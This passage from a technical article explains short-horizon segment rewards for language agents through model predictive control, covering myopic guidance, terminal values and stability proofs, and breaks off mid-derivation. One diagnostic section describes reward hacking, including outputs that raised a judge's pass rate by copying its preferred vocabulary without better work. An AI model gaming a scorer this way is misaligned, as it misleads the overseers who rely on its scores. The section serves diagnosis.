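# Short-horizon segment rewards and the horizon problem in language agents

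## Language agents, segment rewards and receding-horizon control

A language agent is a large language model that carries out a task over a series of turns. In each turn, the model writes a command or a tool call, and the software around it runs the command and returns the result. Many useful tasks take dozens of turns, and developers often can't tell whether the turns were good until the work is finished. They therefore also score the work piece by piece, and use the scores to choose the agent's next action or to train the model. This can be short-sighted, since the highest-scoring piece may not be part of the best overall solution. Control engineers face a similar problem with machines that plan only a short way ahead. Their standard method, model predictive control (MPC), can address it by assigning a value to the state in which the plan ends, or by planning further ahead.

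### A long task and its parts

An agent that repairs a software fault receives a bug report and a copy of the project's code, and has to produce a patch, a set of edits that removes the fault. The prompt in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) gives a typical order of work: restate the problem, get the project's tests running, find the files most likely at fault, write a short script that reproduces the fault, edit the code, then run the script and the tests again. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) ran an agent of this kind on 441 bug reports, some of them in several edited versions. Over 8,649 runs, it took an average of 36.6 steps, with a median of 32 and a cap of 75. In each step, the model reasons about its next action, writes one or more shell commands and receives their output. Run length depends on the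 model. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median repair run took 39 to 42 turns with the 30-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-3 and 70 to 74 with the 550-billion-parameter version.

The terms for describing such a run come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act for reward. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule for choosing the next action in the current situation. For a language agent, it is a probability distribution over texts. The base policy is the model acting without guidance from any score. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the policy from the harness, the software that executes commands, stores memory and handles retries.

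The state is everything about the situation that bears on what can happen next. A repair agent never sees its full state (the files it has not opened are part of it), so in practice the history stands in. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, write the history of a repair agent at step $t$ as

$$h_t = (I, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $I$ is the bug report, each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is an observation, such as the output of a command. The trajectory is the complete sequence of actions and observations, up to the end of the run.

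A segment is a unit of output that receives a single score. For the repair agent, the natural segment is one action with its tool call. In a mathematical solution it could be one reasoning step, and in an essay it could be one sentence. The designer chooses the segment boundaries, which affect when the model receives tool output. If a segment may hold four shell commands, the agent runs all four before the model receives the output of any.

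### Outcome rewards, process rewards and values

An outcome reward scores only the finished sequence. For software repair, Han and colleagues set it to 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. A computer can check this reward, and it comes close to the sequence-level goal, which is what the user wants from the complete task. But it is a single number for thirty-odd steps, so when a run fails, the zero does not distinguish the step that edited the wrong file from the sensible steps before it.

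A process reward scores the steps along the way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the process reward of a whole trajectory as a sum,

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t}),$$

where $x$ is the task and $z_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ steps. The individual scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), which is a model trained to score intermediate steps. In the basic form that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe, a neural network takes in the task and the partial solution and puts out a number, which a further function squeezes into the range between 0 and 1. PRMs learn from different kinds of labels, so a 0.8 from one need not mean the same as a 0.8 from another.

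A value function measures the reward still to come. For a policy $\pi$ that starts from state $s$ it is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(s_k, a_k)\right], \qquad s_0 = s,\quad a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, lets distant rewards count for less. Suppose the outcome reward is the only reward and $\gamma = 1$. Then $V^{\pi}(s)$ is just the probability that the agent, if it carries on from $s$ in its usual way, ends up with a passing patch. An agent that has just found the faulty function has earned no reward yet, but its value has gone up.

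The optimal value $V^{*}(s)$ is the value of $s$ under the best possible policy. It can be far higher than $V^{\pi}(s)$, because a better policy may easily succeed from a state where $\pi$ has almost no chance. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

### What developers do with a segment score

Segment guidance uses scores that arrive before a sequence is finished, either to steer the agent while it runs or to train the model. To steer the agent, a system samples several candidate segments, scores them and continues with the best. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring segments become more likely. Math-Shepherd, a system for mathematical reasoning, is an example of the training use. According to Zheng and colleagues, its developers trained a verifier to score each step of a solution, then used those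 scores as the rewards in reinforcement learning.

Han and colleagues use one learned evaluator both in training and at run time, but only the run-time use is segment guidance in the strict sense. In training, the evaluator scores the completed trajectory against criteria written for that particular bug, and the score is added to the test result. At run time, it scores the history so far plus one candidate action, and the agent continues with the highest-scoring candidates.

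Three search methods come up again and again in work on run-time selection.

Best-of-N is the simplest. It samples $N$ complete outputs from the model, scores each of them and keeps the highest.

Beam search selects among candidates at each step. In *AgentRM* (2025), the version for agents samples a batch of first actions, scores the resulting states, keeps the top few, samples several next actions from each, and repeats until the end. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) adds a variant, lookahead search, that simulates up to $k$ further steps before scoring a candidate. Plain beam search is the case $k = 0$.

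In each round, Monte Carlo tree search descends a tree of possible continuations, favouring branches that look good or that it has rarely tried. It then simulates onwards from the end of that path and uses the resulting reward to update the estimates along it. When the search budget runs out, it returns whichever first action has the highest estimated value, as in the single-step version in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025).

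### The MPC loop

MPC is older than any of this. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to the control and operations research of the 1960s and 1970s, and chemical plants were among its important early applications. The loop runs as follows:

1. Measure the current state $s$.
2. With a model of the system, predict where different sequences of $N$ actions would lead.
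3. Find the sequence with the best predicted total.
4. Carry out its first action and discard the rest.
5. Measure the new state and plan again, with the window moved one step forward.

Because the end of the window keeps moving away, engineers also speak of receding-horizon control. Step 3 needs a definition of "best". Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard one in terms of costs. In terms of rewards it is

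$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k\, r(x_k, a_k) \; + \; \gamma^N\, \bar V(x_N), \qquad x_0 = s,\quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, a_k).$$

Here $f$ is the prediction model, the $x_k$ are predicted states, and each $r(x_k, a_k)$ is a stage reward, earned at one step inside the window. The last term, $\bar V(x_N)$, is the terminal value, which represents all reward earned after the window. Ideally it would equal the optimal value $V^{*}(x_N)$, but in practice it is an approximation, and many controllers set it to zero.

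A heating system shows what the last term is for. Say an office takes three hours to warm up, the staff arrive at eight, and the controller plans two hours ahead, minimising energy use and the discomfort of anyone present. At five in the morning it ought to start the boiler. But its window closes at seven, when the building is still empty, so the cheapest plan is to leave the heating off. By six the window reaches the arrival of the staff, and it is an hour too late. A four-hour window would have prevented this. So would a terminal cost on a cold building at the end of the two hours. (What such a term must satisfy before it comes with guarantees is a matter for control theory.)

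The prediction horizon $N$ is the number of steps the planner evaluates before it chooses. (The $N$ in best-of-N is unrelated and counts samples.) The commitment length is the number of planned steps the controller carries out before it plans again, which is one in the loop above. The two can be set separately, so a controller could plan twenty steps ahead and carry out five before measuring again, which saves computation but delays its response to surprises.

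Control engineers minimise costs, while reinforcement learning mostly maximises rewards. Setting $r = -\ell$, where $r$ is the reward and $\ell$ the cost of a step, converts one problem into the other, so "terminal cost" and "terminal value" are the same term with opposite signs.

Bertsekas points out that the game program AlphaZero has nearly the same architecture as the receding-horizon controllers used for boilers and robots. It searches over a limited number of moves and then evaluates the resulting position with a neural network, which takes the place of the terminal value.

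### From controller to agent

The parts of the loop carry over to a language agent fairly directly.

| Part of the controller | Office heating | Software-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperatures of rooms and walls | History: bug report, commands and outputs so far |
| Control input | Boiler setting | Next segment, an action with its tool call |
| Prediction model | Equations for heat flow | A simulator, or a language model that predicts the output |
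| Stage reward | Minus energy use and discomfort | Process score, if it credits the step itself |
| Terminal value | Minus the cost of starting from a cold building | Process score, if it forecasts eventual success |

Several groups have built agents on this plan. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, apply it to web browsing, where an agent cannot always undo an action, such as placing an order. Their system, WebDreamer, proposes candidate actions and uses a language model to describe the page each would lead to. In one example, the candidates are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box, and the system simulates two steps for each. A language model then rates each simulated path several times as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages the ratings. "Electronics"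 scores highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicks it, observes the real page and repeats the process. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, use a similar method that looks one step ahead. They note that a language environment supplies neither the prediction model nor the costs, so their system has to produce both. One module predicts the next observation, and another converts that prediction into a cost between 0 and 100.

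Control inputs are usually numbers, which an optimiser can adjust in small steps, but a shell command can't be adjusted this way. The counterpart in control is a method that samples candidates and weights them by cost. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (Garrett, Yan and Kingston, 2026) describes controllers that draw candidate sequences $\mathbf{u}$ from a proposal distribution $q$ and reweight them by their total cost $S$, in proportion to $q(\mathbf{u})\,e^{-S(\mathbf{u})}$. Han and colleagues sample their repair agent's next action in proportion to $\pi(a \mid h)\,e^{\beta u(a)}$, where $u$ is the evaluator's score and $\beta$ sets the score's weight. This has the same form, with the language model $\pi$ as the proposal and $\beta u$ as the negative cost.

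A process score could belong in either of the last two rows of the table, so the mapping is uncertain there. WebDreamer applies its rating at the end of an imagined path, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes WebDreamer's language model as a value function. Lu and colleagues assign their cost to a single imagined transition, like a stage cost, but a low cost is supposed to indicate usefulness for the final goal, which makes it seem more like a value. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for each state-action pair and deliberately assumes nothing about whether the score includes future return.

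Best-of-N methods also differ in how they combine step scores. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes one method that multiplies the step scores of a solution and another that takes the lowest, while *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* uses the PRM's final score. It is natural to add up stage rewards, but adding up values would be a mistake because each value already covers the whole remaining future, so the sum would count the same success many times.

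Suppose an agent always takes the segment with the highest score. If the score is a stage reward, the agent is an MPC controller with $N = 1$ and no terminal value. It ignores rewards beyond the current segment, a problem that control theory addresses by adding a terminal value or lengthening the horizon. If the score is instead an accurate estimate of the optimal value of the next state, the same code is an MPC controller with a one-step window and a good terminal value, and it need not be short-sighted. If this second agent still fails, the cause must lie elsewhere, for instance in a set of candidates that contains no good action. The open questions are which role process scores play, and whether a missing terminal value or too short a lookahead explains why agents that follow them fail at long tasks.

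## When the best next segment is not part of the best sequence

Let $u(s,a)$ be the score of segment $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathcal{A}(s)$ the set of candidate segments there. Myopic guidance is the rule

$$\pi_u(s) \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(s)} u(s,a),$$

where $u$ need not contain any future reward. The agent takes the top-scoring segment, moves to the next state and does the same again.

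In the classical version, $u$ is the immediate reward. *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (2007), for instance, defines a myopic policy as one that maximises the expected immediate reward and ignores the effect of the current action on later reward. This amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. Wang and colleagues leave open what their score contains, which affects what their theorems show. The score need not measure reward and could instead be a language model's estimate of how plausible the next step is.

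### A patch now or a test first

Suppose a program crashes when it opens an empty file, and a repair agent is choosing its next segment. It could patch the program to catch the error and continue, which treats only the symptom, or write a test that reproduces the crash, which repairs nothing yet. The stage rewards are 0.9 for the patch and 0.4 for the test. The patch leaves the underlying fault in place and makes it harder to see, so the agent can then earn at most another 0.2, compared with another 0.95 after the test.

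| First segment | Reward now | Best remaining value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the symptom | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Write a reproducing test | 0.4 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

With $u = r$, myopic guidance picks the patch and gives up 0.25. The optimal action value is the sum of the two middle columns,

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V^{*}(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma = 1$ here. Adding the exact remaining value turns a comparison of 0.9 with 0.4 into one of 1.1 with 1.35, and the agent writes the test. The greedy choice was wrong because the patch's lead in immediate reward (0.5) was smaller than its deficit in remaining value (0.75).

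The estimates of remaining value do not have to be exact. If each of the two is off by less than 0.125, the estimated deficit stays above 0.5 and the test still wins. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 2/3, however, the patch has the higher discounted total, so a designer who chooses such a $\gamma$ makes the patch the right answer.

### When the two choices agree

Segment-wise choice is not always a mistake. There are two conditions under which it gives the best sequence.

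**Rewards add up, and segments leave later options alone.** The total is a sum of stage rewards, the score is the stage reward, and no segment affects which states come next. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) writes the last requirement as

$$P(\cdot \mid s,a) = P(\cdot \mid s,a') \quad \text{for all } s, a, a',$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the next state. This is the structure of a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which each choice earns a reward and has no bearing on the next situation. The proof is short. The agent's choices cannot change the states it will meet, so it maximises the sum by maximising each term.

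Real tasks meet this condition only approximately, but the loss grows gradually as a task departs from it. If the choice of segment changes the best remaining value by at most $\Delta$ in every state, each greedy choice loses at most $\Delta$, and a run of $T$ segments loses at most $T\Delta$. The repair runs that Bruno and colleagues recorded averaged about 37 segments, so with $\Delta = 0.01$ the loss over a run of that length could still reach 0.37.

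Translating forty unrelated error messages comes close to this condition. The quality of the whole is roughly the sum of the parts, and a good translation of the third message leaves the thirtieth as easy as it was. (Only roughly, since the messages should use the same word for the same thing.)

If the score ranks segments in the same order as $Q^{*}$, an agent that always picks a top-scoring segment never lowers the best total it can still reach. At the end of a finite task, it has therefore earned $V^{*}(s_0)$, the best total available from the start. This holds even when a segment changes everything that follows, because the ranking already accounts for those effects. The score can be in any units, since only the order matters.

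For chess endings with few pieces, for example, programmers have computed tables that give the result under perfect play and the number of moves to mate. A player who looks up each legal move and takes the quickest forced win never needs to plan, even though one careless move can turn a win into a draw or a loss.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains a value function to predict, for each partial text, the reward of the best full text that extends it. The paper proves that, with unlimited training data and a sufficiently flexible model, the beginning of an optimal text scores at least as high as any other beginning.

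Finding the best sequence requires scoring each segment with its *best* continuation. Suppose the repair agent is bad at using tests and would earn only 0.6 after writing one, instead of 0.95, but would still earn 0.2 after the patch. The totals under its own policy $\pi$ are then 1.0 for the test and 1.1 for the patch, so an exact $Q^{\pi}$ ranks the patch first. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) has a starker example, with a single decision state and $\gamma = 0.9$. One action gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Another gives 9 and returns the agent to the same state, so repeating it forever is worth $9/(1-0.9) = 90$. But the current policy always takes a third action, which gives no reward. Under that policy, no reward follows the 9, so the first two actions have values of 10 and 9, and the greedy choice is the first.

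Answering questions from a knowledge graph can break both conditions. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, and an agent can answer a question by following links from an entity named in the question. Wang and colleagues use this task for most of their experiments. Suppose the question is "In which country was the director of this film born?" The link "country of origin" matches the wording well, but it leads to the country that produced the film. The right first link is "director". Each link determines which links come next, which breaks the first condition. Scoring links by how well they fit the question breaks the second, because a link that fits well may not lead to the answer.

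### Two worst-case results

Wang and colleagues prove that the loss from a greedy choice has no upper limit and that keeping more candidates does not remove the problem.

**Proposition 3.1.** Suppose the score ranks action $a$ above action $b$ in some state $s$, so $u(s,a) > u(s,b)$. Then for any task length $H \ge 2$ and any $M > 0$, there is a deterministic environment in which the greedy policy earns 0 and the best policy earns at least $M$.

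*Proof.* Start in $s$ and offer only $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ leads to a state $s_a$, action $b$ to a state $s_b$, and both moves pay nothing. In each of the two new states only one action is available, and it ends the task. It pays 0 from $s_a$ and $M$ from $s_b$. If $H$ is greater than 2, fill the remaining steps with zero reward. The greedy policy takes $a$ and earns 0, while taking $b$ earns $M$. $\square$

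The score in this proof is not the immediate reward, since both first moves give a reward of zero and $a$ and $b$ would tie. The proof also covers immediate reward if $a$ is changed to give a reward of 1 at once. A policy that is greedy for immediate reward then receives 1, and $M$ can still be arbitrarily large.

"Arbitrarily bad" also depends on rewards having no upper bound. A repair agent's outcome reward is 0 or 1, so $M$ can't exceed 1, and the worst case is certain failure on a task where the agent could have succeeded.

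**Proposition 3.2.** Suppose a beam search keeps at most $B$ partial sequences, ranked by their total score so far. For any $B$, $H \ge 2$ and $M > 0$, there exist an environment and a score for which a unique best sequence earns $M$, but the search discards it at the first step and earns 0.

*Proof.* In the first state, offer one good action $g$ and $B+1$ decoys. Every decoy scores 1 and $g$ scores 0. All later scores are 0. After any decoy, the only remaining action pays 0 and ends the task. After $g$, it pays $M$. At the first step, at least $B$ partial sequences score higher than the one that starts with $g$, so the beam fills up with decoys. The search never returns to $g$. $\square$

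The proof would have worked with only $B$ decoys. The result depends on choosing the environment after the beam width. In a fixed environment with finitely many first actions, a wide enough beam keeps them all, and in the environment of the proof a width of $B+2$ would be enough. But a search that picks its final answer by the same sums would still return a decoy, because a decoy's sum is 1 and the good sequence's sum is 0. So the extra width helps only if something better than $u$, such as a run of the tests, judges the finished sequences. A language model can also easily fill a beam with decoys, for instance by proposing the same attractive patch in eight wordings.

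In both proofs the score is unrelated to the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) has a related construction in which the score measures part of the goal. The goal is the most probable complete text, and greedy decoding picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Say the first token is A with probability 0.4 or Z with probability 0.6. After A the rest of the text is certain, while after Z the probability splits evenly between two continuations. The text that starts with A has probability 0.4, and the two that start with Z have 0.3 each. Greedy decoding takes Z and misses the best text. Log probabilities add up like stage rewards, so this is the patch-or-test example again. Greedy decoding can miss the best text only if that text has a probability of one half or less. Above that, each of its tokens is more likely than all the alternatives together, so greedy decoding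 finds it.

The first proof starts with a fixed score and then constructs an environment that contradicts it. This can't happen to a good value estimate, because it is made for one particular environment. In the environment of the proof, $Q^{*}(s,a) = 0$ and $Q^{*}(s,b) = M$, so a score that ranks $a$ above $b$ has the order backwards. Wang and colleagues conclude that better step-by-step reasoning is not enough for reliable planning over long tasks. Their propositions support this for scores that carry no information about the future, but not for scores that estimate the remaining value well.

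For such estimates there is a guarantee in the other direction, a theorem from Singh and Yee (1994) that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates. Let $\hat V$ be an estimate that differs from $V^{*}$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, and let the agent always maximise $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$. Choosing by $\hat V$ instead of $V^{*}$ costs at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ at the current step. The loss from the next state onwards is at most $\gamma$ times the largest loss from any state, $L$. So $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L$, which gives

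$$L \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The loss is finite and approaches zero as the estimate improves, but the bound is weak for long tasks. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it equals 198 times the error. If all values lie between 0 and 1, an error slightly above 0.005 brings the bound to 1, the largest possible loss, so it is no longer informative. The survey calls the bound pessimistic, and in the patch-or-test example an error of 12 percentage points caused no loss.

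### Telling myopia from other faults

A longer lookahead or a terminal value helps with only some of the reasons an agent fails a long task. Four other faults are easy to confuse with myopia.

| Fault | Test |
|---|---|
| Myopia | Add the exact remaining value to each candidate's score. Does a better segment now win? |
| Wrong reward | Compare two finished runs. Does the total reward rank them differently from the user? |
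| Reward hacking | Optimise harder. Does the score rise while independently judged quality falls? |
| Poor credit assignment | Restore the state before a segment and swap the segment. Does the change in final reward contradict the credit that the segment received? |
| Accumulated execution errors | Supply the plan and all the knowledge it needs. Does the agent still fail? |

A myopic agent gets less total reward than it could. The patch led to a total of 1.1 when 1.35 was available. If the reward is wrong, even maximizing the total can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the scorer also rewards a confident closing summary, and this raises the remaining value after the patch from 0.2 to 0.6. The patch now totals 1.5, so an agent with perfect foresight picks it.

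*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies the test in the table to published reward functions for self-driving cars. It compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher total. The comparison has to specify the discount factor as well as the reward because, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) points out, the two together determine the ordering.

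**Reward hacking.** A reward can rank some runs wrongly and do no damage until optimisation produces those runs. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is actually better, a definition that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates. This definition is too broad to separate hacking from myopia. It also covers the immediate reward when used as a proxy for the total, because the immediate reward ranks "patch first" above "test first" even though testing first earns more in total.

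In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) looks for a sign that the proxy is being exploited, which is that the proxy score rises from one round of optimisation to the next while independently assessed performance falls. Wahi notes that this misses some cases. In one production system, a prompt change raised the pass rate for the stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new outputs copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change, so there was no fall in performance to detect. For a single suspicious run, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests editing out the bad behaviour with as few changes as possible and recomputing the total reward. If the original run still has the higher total, there is probably a loophole.

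**Poor credit assignment** is a fault of training. The final reward may be right, but the algorithm credits the wrong segments. According to *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), when every step receives the final result, training reinforces useless actions in successful runs and suppresses useful actions in failed ones.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that the swap test gives an unbiased estimate of a segment's effect, provided that both branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same policy, verifier and source of randomness. For a repair agent, this means restoring the files and running processes as well as the text of the conversation. In Zhang's example of hidden state, an unseen coin determines the action, and the reward is always 1. The same records would appear whether the action raises the expected reward by a half or lowers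 it by a half. The result of a swap also depends on how the run continues. If the agent continues with its usual policy, the swap measures a difference in $Q^{\pi}$, but testing for myopia requires the best continuation.

Execution errors can accumulate even when an agent chooses every segment well. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and no error can be repaired, then all $t$ steps succeed with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, a 37-step run succeeds about 69% of the time.

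In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this fault with a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, got fewer than half of its runs right by turn 15. Accuracy per turn also fell, so $p^t$ overestimated their success. When the researchers planted errors in the history, the models made more errors of their own. Models that reason before they answer did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

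Execution also matters outside such artificial tasks. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) examines planning, execution and re-planning separately and finds that low-level execution is the main bottleneck for web agents. More structured plans were shorter and more goal-directed, but execution still held the agents back. A better estimate of the remaining value will not help an agent that chooses the right button and then clicks the wrong one.

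## What control theory proves about short horizons and terminal costs

If an agent really fails because of myopia, control theory can show how long a window or how good a terminal cost it needs. Most of the results concern machines with known equations of motion and a cost to minimise, so for most of this section $V$ is the lowest future cost rather than the highest future reward. A system whose state is a single number is enough to show how the results work.

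### A system that doubles at every step

Let $x$ be the distance from a target and $u$ the control, with

$$x^{+} = 2x + u, \qquad \ell(x,u) = x^2 + 3u^2,$$

where $x^{+}$ is the next state and $\ell$ the stage cost. Without control, the distance doubles at every step. Control can stop the growth, but it is expensive.

Suppose that everything after the next state costs $p\,(x^{+})^2$ for some weight $p$. The controller then minimises $x^2 + 3u^2 + p(2x+u)^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

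$$u = -\frac{2p}{3+p}\,x, \qquad x^{+} = \frac{6}{3+p}\,x,$$

and putting this $u$ back into the cost gives a minimum of $\left(1 + \frac{12p}{3+p}\right)x^2$. So if $p_j$ is the weight when $j$ steps remain, then

$$p_0 = 0, \qquad p_{j+1} = 1 + \frac{12\,p_j}{3+p_j}.$$

This is a Riccati recursion, the standard way to solve problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The weights are 0, 1, 4, 7.86, 9.68 and so on, approaching $p^{*} = 5 + 2\sqrt{7} \approx 10.29$, the positive solution of $p^2 = 10p + 3$. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011) uses the matrix version for a system with two state variables.

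A controller with prediction horizon $N$ and no terminal cost has $N-1$ steps left after its first action, so it uses the weight $p_{N-1}$ and multiplies $x$ by the same factor at every step.

| Horizon $N$ | Weight on next state | $x$ multiplied by | Total cost from $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | infinite |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | infinite |
| 3 | 4 | 0.857 | 18.54 |
| 4 | 7.86 | 0.553 | 10.49 |
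| Infinite | 10.29 | 0.451 | 10.29 |

With $N=1$, the next state lies outside the window, so the controller minimizes cost by doing nothing. With $N=2$, it applies $u = -0.5x$, but any correction weaker than $u = -x$ lets the distance from zero grow. The system therefore diverges under both controllers, even though each has a perfect model and solves its planning problem exactly. With $N=3$, the controller brings $x$ to zero, at a cost 80% above the lowest possible. With $N=4$, the excess falls to 2%.

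Only the weight in the second column affects the action, so a weight of 4 has the same effect whether it comes from two further steps of lookahead or from a terminal cost of $4x^2$ after a single step. With a terminal cost of $10.29x^2$, the one-step controller multiplies $x$ by 0.451 and matches the infinite-horizon optimum.

### Exact and rough terminal costs

The last result holds far beyond this example. The optimal cost over an infinite future, $V_\infty$, satisfies the Bellman equation

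$$V_\infty(x) = \min_u \left[\ell(x,u) + V_\infty(f(x,u))\right],$$

where $f$ gives the next state. Planning $N$ steps with $V_\infty$ as the terminal cost amounts to substituting this equation into itself until it covers $N$ steps. The first planned action is therefore optimal for every $N \ge 1$. In the scalar example, the Riccati recursion turns 10.29 into 10.29 however often one applies it.

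Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, list two conditions. The discount factor must be the same inside the window, on the terminal cost and in the definition of the value function. There must also be no constraints beyond the window, because otherwise the exact terminal cost cannot be attained.

Hamze and colleagues also cite an argument by Bertsekas that planning ahead from an approximate terminal cost is one step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation. They conclude that the controller is more accurate than its terminal cost. This is often true in the scalar example with $N=1$. A weight of 8 is too low by 2.29, but the resulting controller's total cost is 10.46, which is 0.17 above the optimum. A weight of 20 is almost double the true value and gives a total cost of 10.81.

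But Newton's method can overshoot if it starts far from the solution. A weight of 4 is 6.29 too low, and it makes the controller's cost 8.25 too high. With a weight of 3 or less, $x$ never shrinks. In this system, overestimating the future cost is much safer than underestimating it.

Hamze and colleagues train their terminal cost by reinforcement learning and use it in a controller that plans three steps ahead for a truck in simulated highway traffic. This controller had no collisions and the lowest cost of all the configurations they tested. The others were the same kind of controller with zero terminal cost, one that estimated the terminal cost by simulating a simple driving policy, and the learned policy without planning.

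### The terminal-cost theorem

A terminal cost does not have to equal $V_\infty$ to guarantee that the system reaches its target. Assume that the target is a state where the system can rest at zero cost, and that every other state has a positive stage cost. The designer chooses a terminal set $X_f$ around the target and a terminal cost $F \ge 0$ on it. For every $x$ in $X_f$ there must be a permitted action $\kappa(x)$ that keeps the system in $X_f$ and satisfies

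$$F\big(f(x,\kappa(x))\big) \le F(x) - \ell(x,\kappa(x)).$$

Some local controller lowers the terminal cost at each step by at least that step's stage cost. The plan must end in $X_f$.

The proof compares two successive plans.

1. In state $x$, the controller finds an optimal plan $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ with predicted states $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Its total cost is $V_N(x)$, and $x_N$ lies in $X_f$.
2. The controller carries out $u_0$ and reaches $x_1$. One plan from there is to keep the remaining actions $u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ and add $\kappa(x_N)$ at the end. This plan is permitted, and it also ends in $X_f$.
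3. Compared with the old plan, the new one saves $\ell(x,u_0)$. At the far end, it replaces $F(x_N)$ with $\ell(x_N,\kappa(x_N)) + F(f(x_N,\kappa(x_N)))$, which is no larger.
4. The best plan from $x_1$ costs no more than this one, so $V_N(x_1) \le V_N(x) - \ell(x,u_0)$.

$V_N$ therefore falls at every step by at least the stage cost. A function that falls in this way is called a Lyapunov function. Since $V_N$ can't go below zero, the stage costs over the whole run add up to at most $V_N(x_0)$. They must therefore tend to zero, which takes the system to its target. (Full stability also rules out large excursions from nearby starting points, for which $V_N$ has to be small near the target.)

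In the scalar example, take $F(x) = px^2$. The condition becomes $1 + 12p/(3+p) \le p$, which holds exactly when $p \ge 10.29$. A weight of 20 meets the condition, but a weight of 8 fails it even though its controller works well, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding up the inequality along the local controller's path shows that any $F$ meeting the condition is at least as large as the true remaining cost.

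Steps 2 and 3 rely on the terminal constraint, which requires the plan to end in $X_f$. If $x_N$ lay outside $X_f$, there might be no permitted action that satisfies the inequality, and the new plan could be impossible or have a higher cost. Suppose the control in the scalar example is limited to $|u| \le 1$. The optimal feedback $u = -1.549x$ then stays within the limit only for $|x| \le 0.646$, so this interval is a suitable terminal set. A one-step plan can reach it from any $|x| \le 0.823$. From $x = 0.9$ the planner needs a plan longer than $N=1$, and from $|x| \ge 1$ no controller can reach the target.

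Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues (2026) avoid terminal conditions in *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* for two reasons. A terminal constraint usually shrinks the set of starting states from which the controller works, and a terminal cost makes it harder to compare the final cost with the true optimum. Hamze and colleagues face another difficulty with a truck in traffic. Other vehicles can enter the truck's surroundings after the window ends, so nobody can guarantee that the truck will stay in a safe terminal set.

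### How long is long enough?

A controller with neither a terminal cost nor a terminal constraint can still be stable if its horizon is long enough, and a version of the same proof gives the conditions under which this holds.

Without a terminal cost, the Bellman equation gives $V_N(x) = \ell(x,u_0) + V_{N-1}(x_1)$. At $x_1$ the controller again plans $N$ steps, so its new total is $V_N(x_1)$, which is at least $V_{N-1}(x_1)$. The difference is the extra cost that comes into view when the window moves forward. If it is at most a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the stage cost just paid, then

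$$V_N(x_1) \le V_N(x) - \alpha\,\ell(x,u_0).$$

This is the relaxed dynamic-programming inequality. It has the same form as the result of step 4 above, except that $V_N$ has to fall by only a share $\alpha$ of the stage cost, with $0 < \alpha \le 1$. Adding it up over the run gives

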